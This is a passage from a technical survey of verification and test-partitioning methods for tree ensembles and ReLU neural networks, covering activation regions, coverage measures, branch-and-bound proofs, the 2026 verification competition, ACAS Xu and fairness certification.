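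Most of these combinations contain no input. If one tree tests whether x ≤ 0 and another tests whether x ≤ 5, one of the four combinations of results is impossible, because no x is both at most 0 and greater than 5. Counting thresholds gives an upper bound on how many combinations contain inputs. Twenty-five trees of depth 10 make at most 25 × 1,023 = 25,575 comparisons. If all of them involve a single variable, they cut its range into at most 25,576 intervals. If they involve six variables, the thresholds form a grid of at most about 6 × 10^21 cells, still a tiny fraction of 10^75. With hundreds of variables, the bound excludes nothing, because the trees can test different variables and their results rarely conflict.

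*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool built on this principle. VoTE starts with the whole input space and follows the first tree down to a leaf. It then takes the box that belongs to this leaf into the second tree, splits it there, and continues through the remaining trees. If a comparison leaves no inputs on a branch, VoTE abandons that branch and everything below it. At each comparison it first follows the answer that leaves fewer inputs, since a small set is likely to become empty soon. On one task this order was about 3 to 12 times faster than always starting with the left answer or always starting with the right. After the last tree, every input in the box has the same output, so VoTE checks the box against the requirement only once.

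VoTE was tried on two tasks. In one, a model predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, using six numbers that include distance and speed. In the other, a model recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each.

| Task | Ensemble | Inputs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 25 boosted trees, depth 15 | all | 2.4 hours |
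| Collision | forest of 25 trees, depth 20 | boxes around 3,000 test cases | 42 minutes |
| Digits | forest of 25 trees, depth 20 | small changes to the test images | 26 minutes |
| Digits | 4 trees, depth 10 | all | completed |
| Digits | 5 trees, depth 10 | all | stopped after 72 hours |

The first row is the most impressive, because 25 trees of depth 15 have about 10^113 conceivable combinations and an ordinary desktop computer processed all the feasible ones. As the researchers added trees to the collision model, the number of regions kept growing exponentially, but by a smaller factor each time, whereas growth did not slow in this way for the digits.

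The two rows with restricted inputs concern robustness, meaning that the answer stays correct under small changes to the input. For the collision model, VoTE let every input vary by up to 5 per cent of its scale. The forest in the table classified 94.5 per cent of the test cases correctly, but was correct throughout the surrounding box for only 29.6 per cent. Some of these boxes probably cross the real border between a collision and a near miss, so giving the same answer throughout them would be wrong. That explanation hardly applies to the digits, where VoTE changed pixels by at most one grey level within a 5 × 5 pixel window that it moved across the image. The most robust forest failed somewhere for 16 per cent of the images. In one case, an invisible change to a single pixel made a forest misclassify the image.

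VoTE's regions are equivalence classes for the model's output, but the same output can be correct for some inputs in a region and wrong for others. The regions are boxes and the border between collisions and near misses is curved, so some boxes along it will contain both.

### Linear regions

A neural network can have similar regions if its units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. A ReLU is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise, and the activation pattern records which units are on. For a fixed pattern, the network only multiplies the inputs by constants and adds the results. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a linear region, which has flat sides and no dents.

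For example, three units might take two inputs, x and y. Unit 1 is on if x > 0, unit 2 if y > 0 and unit 3 if x + y > 1. Each condition divides the plane along a line. Three units have eight possible on/off patterns, but if units 1 and 2 are off, x + y is at most 0, so unit 3 must be off too. This rules out one pattern and leaves seven regions.

No other choice of three lines does better. A new line crosses each existing line at most once, so the nth line passes through at most n regions and splits each in two. Starting from the undivided plane, this gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. For one layer of n units with d inputs, the general upper bound is

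C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. A hundred units have at most 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 1.9 × 10^13 with ten. With a hundred inputs or more, the bound reaches 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and geometry no longer rules out any pattern. Even the small MNIST images have 784 inputs.

Further layers cut these regions again, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that the count usually does not explode with depth. For networks with random starting weights, the average number of patterns grows no faster than the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In their experiments, the counts stayed about this size during training. For 1,000 units and two inputs, that is on the order of a million regions instead of 2^1000.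 But for 784 inputs, 1,000^784 is far larger than 2^1000, so the result does not help with images.

In *DISCO Verification* (2021), Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues counted the regions of small trained networks exactly. Their program goes through the units one at a time and uses a solver to check whether each can be on, off or either, given the choices made so far. If both are possible, it copies the problem and pursues each version separately. Some of the networks had learned to multiply numbers between 0.5 and 2, and others to detect a white pixel, representing an obstacle, in the lower half of a tiny image.

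Most of the multiplication networks had ten to a hundred times fewer regions than Hanin and Rolnick's bound, although the number still appeared to grow exponentially with the number of units. Listing the regions took 2.7 seconds for a network with 21 units and three inputs, 13 seconds for 28 units and four inputs, and 381 seconds for 35 units and five inputs. A solver checked the last network in only a tenth of a second without splitting the inputs into regions. Splitting did help with the image networks. With 7 × 7 pixels, the check took 23 minutes after the inputs were divided into linear regions, but without that step it had not finished after 10,000 seconds.

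Girard-Satabin and colleagues also drew 10,000 random inputs and recorded which region each fell in. In some networks, a very small number of regions contained almost 70 per cent of the inputs. The researchers suggest proving the requirement only for the regions that contain the most inputs, as a partial verification that takes less work. Such a proof would cover most of ordinary operation but leave out the unusual inputs that safety engineers tend to worry about.

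Developers can also train a network to have fewer regions by pushing the borders away from the training examples. In some cases this reduced the count by a factor of ten to a hundred, with some loss of accuracy. The time needed to list the regions fell from 227 to 16 seconds for one network but rose from 0.7 to 17 seconds for another. Later tools draw the regions of much larger networks, but only on a slice of the input space. *SplineCam* (2023), by Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, computes them exactly on a two-dimensional plane.

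A linear region can contain inputs with different labels, so even a complete list of regions would not be a list of equivalence classes. For example, a network might have a single unit that is on for x > 0, where the network's output is x − 3, and a positive output might mean "obstacle". The linear region x > 0 then contains inputs with both labels, and the border between them is at x = 3. Borders between labels are always flat inside a linear region, so a program can find them by solving linear equations and inequalities, and they split the region into no more parts than there are labels. This makes linear regions convenient units for a proof. All inputs in a part get the same label, but whether that label is correct depends on what each image shows. The division is also much finer than necessary, since neighbouring regions often have the same label throughout.

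### Rules that ignore most units

One way to get larger regions is to fix only the units that matter for the label. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) look for rules such as "if units 3 and 17 of this layer are on and unit 8 is off, the label is 7". In a layer of 100 units, a rule that fixes ten of them covers up to 2^90 on/off patterns.

Gopinath and colleagues run many examples through the network and record the on/off states of the neurons in one layer, along with the predicted label. They then train a decision tree to predict the label from those states. Each path to a leaf with only one label becomes a candidate rule, and a solver searches for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different label. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the inputs that satisfy the rule form an equivalence class for that label. If it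 finds a counterexample, the rule needs further conditions. The researchers applied the method to a digit classifier and to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions.

Assigning a new input to one of these regions only requires running the network once and checking a few units, so the regions meet a requirement that human categories of images often fail. They meet the other requirements less well. The rules that the solver confirms may not cover all inputs, and the proofs become harder as the network grows. An operator also cannot run a train in a way that avoids all inputs in a region such as "unit 8 is off".

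### Images joined by an unchanging output

Another approach uses the network's output instead of its units. Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, place two inputs in the same class if the network's output stays constant along some path between them. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022) gives the underlying theory, in which the classes are the connected pieces of the set of inputs that share an output.

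A linear function shows how to find such a path. Consider a function that takes inputs x, y and z and returns two outputs, x + 2y + 2z and 3x + y + 5z. A step in the direction (8, 1, −5) changes the first output by 8 + 2 − 10 = 0 and the second by 24 + 1 − 25 = 0. The class of any point is therefore the straight line through it in this direction. In a neural network, the directions that leave the output unchanged vary from point to point, so the classes are curved.

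The researchers' algorithm, SiMEC, looks for directions in which the outputs have zero rate of change at the current input. It finds them by multiplying the transposed matrix of derivatives by the matrix itself and taking the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. It takes a short step in one of these directions, then computes the directions again at the new point. Every step adds error because the step is straight and the class is curved. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024), which applies the algorithm to transformers, the type of network behind language models, notes the resulting trade-off between reliability and speed. The path can also leave the range of meaningful inputs, for example by giving a pixel a brightness of 257 on a scale that ends at 255. The algorithm can stop there or move the point back into the range, but the corrected path may approximate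 the class poorly.

The original method excluded ReLUs, whose response has a kink at zero. Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, extended it to ReLUs, to the convolutional layers common in image recognition and to networks that store information between inputs. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs, they put the dimension of each class at 774. They calculated that exploring a class systematically, by either moving forwards or staying put along each of 774 independent directions, would lead to 2^774 points after one round and 2^7740 after ten, a number with 2,330 digits. SiMEC therefore takes one random direction per step. The walk hardly ever visits the same image twice, so it is a good source of new examples, but it never establishes where the class ends.

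There are also infinitely many such classes. An image that the network gives a probability of 0.92 belongs to a different class from one it gives 0.921, although both have the same label. Benfenati and Marta suggest collecting the classes over an interval, such as all outputs between 0.90 and 0.94, by combining SiMEC with a second algorithm that moves from one class to another.

Gleirscher and colleagues avoid this problem when they adapt the construction to their railway obstacle detector. They give the network a single output, where exactly 1 means "obstacle" and any lower value means "no obstacle", so all images labelled "obstacle" share an output. Their design also has a second channel that uses conventional image processing, where each class consists of the images that follow the same path through the code. They use the classes as the basis of a statistical test for overlooked kinds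 of obstacle.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, continue this work by analysing a network's layers to divide the images into clusters and equivalence classes. They argue that testers can claim comprehensive coverage of a trained network only if their tests take its internal structure into account. This is reasonable, since testers otherwise do not know which parts of the learned function their samples have reached. Whether the classes allow comprehensive coverage depends on how many there are, whether anyone can compute them and what their members have in common.

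### The shape of decision regions

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the images labelled "obstacle" form several separate pieces, but studies of image classifiers suggest that there may be only one. In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) searched for paths between pairs of images with the same predicted label along which the label stays the same. They found such paths even though the straight line between two images often leaves the region. In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved that, for certain types of unit, the region of each label is connected whenever no layer has more units than the network has inputs. Many image networks have wider layers, so the theorem does not apply to them, and the experiments covered only a sample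 of pairs. But if the "obstacle" images of a rail detector do form a single piece, they all belong to one class, which a single test image covers, so the partition does not help the tester choose among them.

Computing the classes is also difficult. Finding a path between two images shows that they are in the same class, but a failed search does not prove that they are in different ones. This matters because the test has to assign every sampled image to a class. In the rail design, SiMEC's special directions do not guide the search either. The output cannot rise above 1, so where a smooth network reaches 1, its slope is zero in every direction (apart from images at the limits of the brightness scale). The algorithm then has no basis for preferring one direction and can only move arbitrarily until the output drops. The probabilistic assessment by Gleirscher and colleagues uses assumed error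 rates and does not compute the classes of a trained detector.

The members of a class may also have nothing in common that a person would recognise. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started with an image of one object and moved it step by step towards an image of another, choosing steps that hardly affected the network's confidence. The resulting images looked like the second object to a person, but the network still gave them the first label with high confidence. Its confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the starting image to the final one. A region with nearly constant output can therefore contain both a correctly labelled image and a plainly mislabelled one, joined by a continuous path.

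Adversarial examples are evidence of the opposite weakness. Benfenati and Marta recall a picture of a king penguin that a classifier labelled a chihuahua after a little noise was added. The image looks almost the same but the output changes, so a border between the network's regions must run close to the original picture. In standard networks, such borders lie close to most ordinary images. A category like "clear photograph of a penguin" therefore contains both passes and failures, however carefully a person defines it. VoTE's one-pixel failure shows that tree ensembles have the same weakness.

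How much this matters depends on which form of the uniformity hypothesis the safety claim relies on. An adversarial example requires a change in a particular direction, and random noise of the same size usually does not change the label. A category can therefore have a very low failure rate under natural conditions even though its inputs do not all get the same verdict. This is enough for the probabilistic form of the hypothesis, provided that nobody deliberately manipulates the images, but not for the original form, which requires the verdicts to be uniform.

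Gleirscher and colleagues recommend checking for adversarial examples before starting the statistical test. In their example, the network detects only one of two similar vehicles on a level crossing. For the search, they point to a method by Sun and colleagues that measures how thoroughly tests exercise a network's units. This measure is analogous to MC/DC, a criterion for conventional safety-critical software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

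### Neuron coverage

Measures of this kind go back to *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei, Cao and colleagues, which introduced neuron coverage. This is the share of a network's units, or neurons, whose value rises above a chosen threshold on at least one test. Pei and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for code coverage, which is uninformative for networks. In the networks they examined, a handful of randomly chosen inputs activated at most about a third of the units. They also used neuron coverage to guide a search for inputs on which several networks for the same task disagreed, and found thousands of errors.

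Neuron coverage is a very weak requirement. Each unit divides the inputs into those that activate it and those that do not, and full coverage requires only one test that activates each unit. A hundred units therefore need at most a hundred tests, however many of the 2^100 possible activation patterns occur. The difference is similar to that between testing each value of 50 road categories and testing every combination of values. Later measures use finer divisions. *DeepGauge* (2018), by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, divides the range of values that each unit takes during training into many sections and counts how many of them the tests reach.

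Finer sections did not solve the problem. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space, while natural images were sparse in it. They concluded that earlier studies probably found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because they achieved high coverage. This is a serious problem for a partition, because if almost every section contains both correct and incorrect inputs, testing one input reveals little about the others in its section.

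Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated test suites with and without an incentive to increase neuron coverage. Suites with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural images and produced a more lopsided distribution of predicted labels.

Defenders of structural measures have replied by changing what they count. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), by Gerasimou and colleagues, first identifies the units that contribute most to the network's decisions. It then groups each unit's values into a few clusters and requires tests to cover the combinations. Six units with three clusters each give 729 combinations, few enough to test. This comes closer to equivalence partitioning than earlier measures do, but the choice of units and clusters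 depends on the available data, and nobody has proved that inputs in the same combination all pass or all fail.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that the earlier measures failed because they treated units one by one. Their replacement describes how the values in a whole layer vary together. It correlated with the diversity of image and text test suites, and using it to guide test generation exposed more varied errors. Diversity is a sensible aim when choosing among many possible tests, but it does not support the uniformity hypothesis, because a suite can spread evenly over a network's internal states and still contain only one image from a region where other images fail.

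## Splitting the input space until every region can be proved safe

Running a network on one input does not prove how it behaves on the other inputs in the same region. A program can instead compute limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in a region of the input space, and compare them with the specification. If the limits are too wide to give an answer, the program divides the region and tries again on each part.

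### Bounding, checking and splitting

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the output over the region.
2. If every output between the bounds satisfies the specification, accept the region.
3. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample by running the network on individual inputs. If one turns up, the property is false.
4. If none turns up, split the region and repeat the steps for each part.

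Calculating the bounds layer by layer is called bound propagation, and the search built around it is called branch and bound.

Suppose a network has one input x, two ReLUs and the output y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), and we want to prove that y is at most 0.8 for every x from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives the simplest bounds by computing a range for each unit and then combining the ranges. Over the whole region, the first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. The upper bound of 1 is too high to prove that y stays at or below 0.8, but no counterexample exists, so the program splits the region.

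| Region of x | relu(x) | relu(x − 0.5) | Bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | split at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | split at 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | proved |

Three regions cover all inputs, and the property holds in each. (They share end points, which does not affect the proof.)

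The true output rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there. The first bounds were too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both receive the same x. An output of 1 would require x to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second. Smaller regions reduce this error. To the right of 0.5, a region of width w gives bounds of 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, so proving y ≤ 0.8 requires regions no wider than 0.3. Proving y ≤ 0.51 by repeated halving takes 65 regions. The statement y ≤ 0.5 is also true, but no finite number of halvings proves it with these bounds. The number of regions therefore depends on the gap between the specified limit and the true maximum output, as well as on the network.

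Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For any slope α between 0 and 1, relu(z) is at least αz. Since relu(x) = x for x from 0 to 1, y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5). With α = 0, this gives only y ≤ 1, but with α = 1 it gives y ≤ 0.5 over the whole region. The verification tool α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent and splits regions where the resulting bounds are still too wide. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual contest combine linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

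### Proof instead of a uniformity hypothesis

The bounds in the last row of the table hold for every x from 0.75 to 1, so no single input has to represent the others and the uniformity hypothesis is not needed. Inputs in an accepted region may produce many different outputs, but the proof shows that they all pass, which makes the region an equivalence class in the sense of equal verdicts.

Branch and bound splits a region because its bounds were too wide to prove it safe, and the two halves may behave identically, whereas testers using believed equivalence split a region because two of its members gave different results. In the example, the three regions could be merged into one once the proof is complete.

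The proof depends on the verification tool. Many tools analyse the network in exact real arithmetic, but the computer running it rounds numbers. Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to miss the specified limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, counterexamples have had to meet the input limits exactly. A tool still earns its points if its counterexample's output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise tools that report a proof.

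Tools can also contain ordinary programming errors. One benchmark in the competition has counterexamples designed to be hard to find. The organisers penalised the tool NeuralSAT for eight answers on the benchmark's 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, for one. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require tools to output their proofs.

### How many regions a proof may need

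Halving the range of each of five inputs four times gives 2^20 regions, about a million, which a computer can process. A small greyscale image has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range just once gives 2^784 regions, about 10^236. Branch and bound avoids much of this work because it stops splitting a region once the bounds on the output are tight enough to prove it safe. But when hundreds of pixels contribute to an output, halving the range of one pixel hardly narrows the bounds.

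No known method avoids exponential growth in every case. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying networks with piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs, is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Here a solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

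One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions like "p or q or not r". To encode it as a ReLU network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit relu(r − p − q) is 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of all such units is 0 exactly when every condition holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also adds up relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each of these terms is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. With m conditions and v variables, the network needs m + 2v units. Some input makes both sums 0 exactly when the conditions can be satisfied.

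The competition includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, using the same number of units as this construction. Four tools solved all of them within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. This is consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns the hardest cases as problems grow. An engineer therefore cannot use NP-completeness alone to predict how long a particular network will take to verify.

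### Splitting on units instead of inputs

A program can also split according to whether a unit is on or off. In the worked example, the second unit is off up to x = 0.5 and on above it. When the unit is off, y = x, and x is at most 0.5. When it is on, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. These two cases prove that y ≤ 0.5, which repeated halving with interval bounds could not prove.

Fixing every unit as on or off leaves one of the linear regions described earlier, where a program can compute the exact maximum of the output. The search therefore always ends, after at most 2^n cases if n units can be either on or off in the starting region. The program can also accept a case as soon as its bounds prove the case safe, often with many units not yet fixed.

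Splitting on units helps with images when the pixels differ only slightly from a given picture. Thousands of inputs may vary, but many units stay on or off throughout the region and need no split. Fixing one of the remaining units also removes a source of error in the bounds for every later layer. The French tool PyRAT therefore splits on inputs for small problems and on units for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does both at once.

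The number of open units also depends on how the network represents its function, so two networks with identical behaviour can need very different numbers of regions. Suppose a unit is always on and passes on the value z. Replacing it with relu(z − t) − relu(t − z) + t gives the same z but adds two units that switch at z = t. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter contains networks altered in a similar way, which behave like the originals but are harder to verify. The two best tools solved all 120 of its problems, while PyRAT solved 78 per cent.

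### The collision-avoidance networks ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and it has five outputs, one for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is a full specification because its input condition limits five numbers and its output condition compares five scores. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 verification problems.

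The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each solved all 186 problems, proving that the property held in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for most problems, though one took 25 seconds. Newer hardware explains part of the improvement, because all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

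The results of another entrant, SuperSimple, show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds with techniques that α,β-CROWN also uses, but it never splits a region. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

ACAS Xu is the strongest evidence that a finite partition can verify a learned system. The regions cover every input that the properties apply to, and the proofs do not rely on samples. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because each is a specific encounter that engineers can examine. But the results cover only one advisory at a time. They do not show whether the aircraft stay apart after a series of advisories, which depends on how the situation develops.

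Splitting the inputs has also helped other verification methods. Naseer and colleagues use model checking, which explores all the states of a system. By dividing the input domain and reducing the number of states, they cut the running time by a factor of up to 8,000 compared with their earlier tool and handled networks with about 80 times as many parameters. The techniques have also reached commercial engineering software. Since release R2026a, MathWorks has provided a guide to the ACAS Xu proofs, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

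### Certifying fairness region by region

Some properties compare the outputs for two inputs instead of limiting the output for one. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) verifies individual fairness, which requires a network to make the same prediction for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. Stating this property doesn't require knowing the correct prediction. The solver receives two copies of the network and searches for two such people who get different predictions.

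Fairify divides the range of each attribute into intervals and forms a region from every combination of intervals. One region contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, with similar limits on their other attributes. Within a region, interval bounds show that many units are always off, so Fairify removes them and passes the smaller network to a solver. If the solver reaches its time limit, Fairify also removes units that were off in a simulation. Any proof found after this second removal applies only to the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest using in place of the original.

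The experiments covered 25 networks trained on three public datasets, with 30 minutes for each network. The table adds up the results of all the networks for each dataset.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Regions per network | Proved fair | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 510 | 27% | 10% | 63% |
| German credit, sex | 5 | 201 | 21% | 23% | 57% |
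| US census, race | 12 | 16,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% |

One counterexample shows that a network violates the property, and Fairify found at least one for 19 of the 25 networks. With smaller regions and an hour for each network, it found violations in three more. It did not prove any network fair over its whole input space. Much of the unsettled share in the table consists of regions that Fairify did not reach in time, so it is weak evidence about whether those regions are fair.

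Results varied widely between networks. Fairify settled all 201 regions for two German credit networks of similar size, with 23 and 24 units. It proved one fair in 199 regions and the other in only six. A division of applicants that works well for proving one network fair can therefore work poorly for another trained on the same task.

Splitting the inputs into smaller regions helped because it let Fairify remove many of the networks' units, on average between 76 and 96 per cent for the bank marketing networks. Without splitting, the solver settled only one of the 25 networks in 30 hours, and Biswas and Rajan report the same outcome when they split the inputs but removed no units.

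A fairness proof also leaves out most of what a lender would want from a network, since a network that rejects every applicant satisfies the property. The regions include combinations of attributes that hardly anyone has. One published counterexample is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week, which counts as much as a counterexample involving typical applicants.

### Results of the 2026 competition

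*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

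The 94 per cent is not a success rate for networks in general, because participants proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include in the main track, and some proposers had removed problems that were too easy. α,β-CROWN's results on individual benchmarks are more informative.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
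| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every problem for VGG16, by far the largest network in the table, but some of those problems let only a single pixel vary. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and have only two or three layers, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark's designers had removed almost all problems with counterexamples, however, so it might not expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs.)

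No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power, and two of the three correctly classify more than 95 per cent of the German test images. Even so, α,β-CROWN found permitted pixel changes that caused a misclassification in 36 of 45 cases.

### Finding all inputs that satisfy a property

When a property holds for some inputs and fails for others, engineers can keep splitting the input space after finding a counterexample to approximate the set of inputs that satisfy the property. This shows roughly where the network is safe to use, which a single counterexample does not. The program records regions where the property holds throughout and regions where it fails throughout, and splits only the rest.

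In the worked example, the property y ≤ 0.3 holds exactly for x from 0 to 0.3. After three rounds of halving, interval bounds prove that it holds from 0 to 0.25 and fails above 0.375, which leaves an eighth of the range undecided. Each further round halves the undecided part, so after ten rounds in total, less than 0.1 per cent of the range is undecided. The regions where the property is proved to hold form an inner approximation of the set of inputs that satisfy it. Adding the undecided regions gives an outer approximation, which contains every such input.

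This comes close to dividing the inputs into those that pass and those that fail, which a tester could not do without already knowing every fault. The program finds the border without that knowledge, except for a thin undecided strip where a backup system could take over. With more input variables, however, the strip contains many more regions. If the range of each of five variables is halved four times, a border at a fixed value of one variable passes through 16^4 = 65,536 of the roughly one million boxes, and a slanted border can pass through more.

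Some tools therefore use shapes with sloping sides, which follow such a border more closely than boxes do. CORA repeatedly narrows its search to a region that encloses the inputs that might violate the property. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can compute the complete set of counterexamples for some networks, but this exact analysis takes more computation than its other methods.

### Properties that nobody can write down

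All these methods require a specification in terms of the network's inputs. For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on angles and speeds, but "contains a pedestrian" cannot be written as limits on pixel values, so a verifier cannot prove that a network detects every pedestrian.

For images, researchers usually prove robustness to small changes in the pixels. A person supplies the correct label for one image, and the proof shows that the network gives the same label throughout the surrounding region. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66 per cent, the tool proved that the answer stayed correct when each colour value changed by up to two levels out of 255. With changes of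 up to eight levels, the best network classified 57.2 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, and the tool proved that the answer stayed correct for 35.5 per cent.

If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take five levels, one such proof covers 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147. But a new photograph falls outside the proved region if even one of its values differs from the known image by three levels. Two pictures taken a moment apart from a moving car will usually differ by more than that. Regions around known images therefore fail the completeness requirement, because almost none of the images the camera will record fall inside them.

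The most direct reply is to define the images by how they are generated. In one competition benchmark, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together, they form one network with five inputs, and "a vehicle at this distance" now has a formal definition. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

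This makes it possible to split a few meaningful quantities instead of thousands of pixels. But the generator is also a trained network, so it may never produce certain kinds of vehicle, or may produce pictures in which no vehicle is recognisable. The proof covers only the generator's pictures, so someone still has to show that they represent what a real camera would record.

Geometry can define input regions without a learned generator. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The best tools proved that the label stayed correct in 93 of 100 problems and found counterexamples in six. But the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A useful guarantee for a robot would have to cover movements many thousands of times larger.

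Another reply is that incomplete specifications are still worth proving. Fairness and robustness can be proved without showing that a network's answers are right, but tools have found real violations of both. Developers can also separate perception from control, using one network to estimate positions and speeds and another to choose the action. A verifier can then check the second network against a full specification, as it does for ACAS Xu. This is probably the best use of the method in a system with a camera, but the proof holds only if the estimates are correct. Checking them still requires people to judge individual images, which they can do without a written definition of a pedestrian.

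## Grouping the states of a system that acts over time

Each ACAS Xu proof covers a single advisory, but in flight the networks issue a new one every second, and each advisory changes the aircraft positions on which the next one depends. In this section, "learned state space" means the set of situations that a controller and its surroundings can reach, except in the part on recurrent networks, where it means the network's internal states.

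### Safe steps and unsafe runs

A car can obey the rule "brake whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres ahead" at every moment and still hit the obstacle. If it is travelling at 30 metres per second and decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 56 metres to stop. A verifier that checks one decision at a time would find no violation, because the rule contains no condition on speed.

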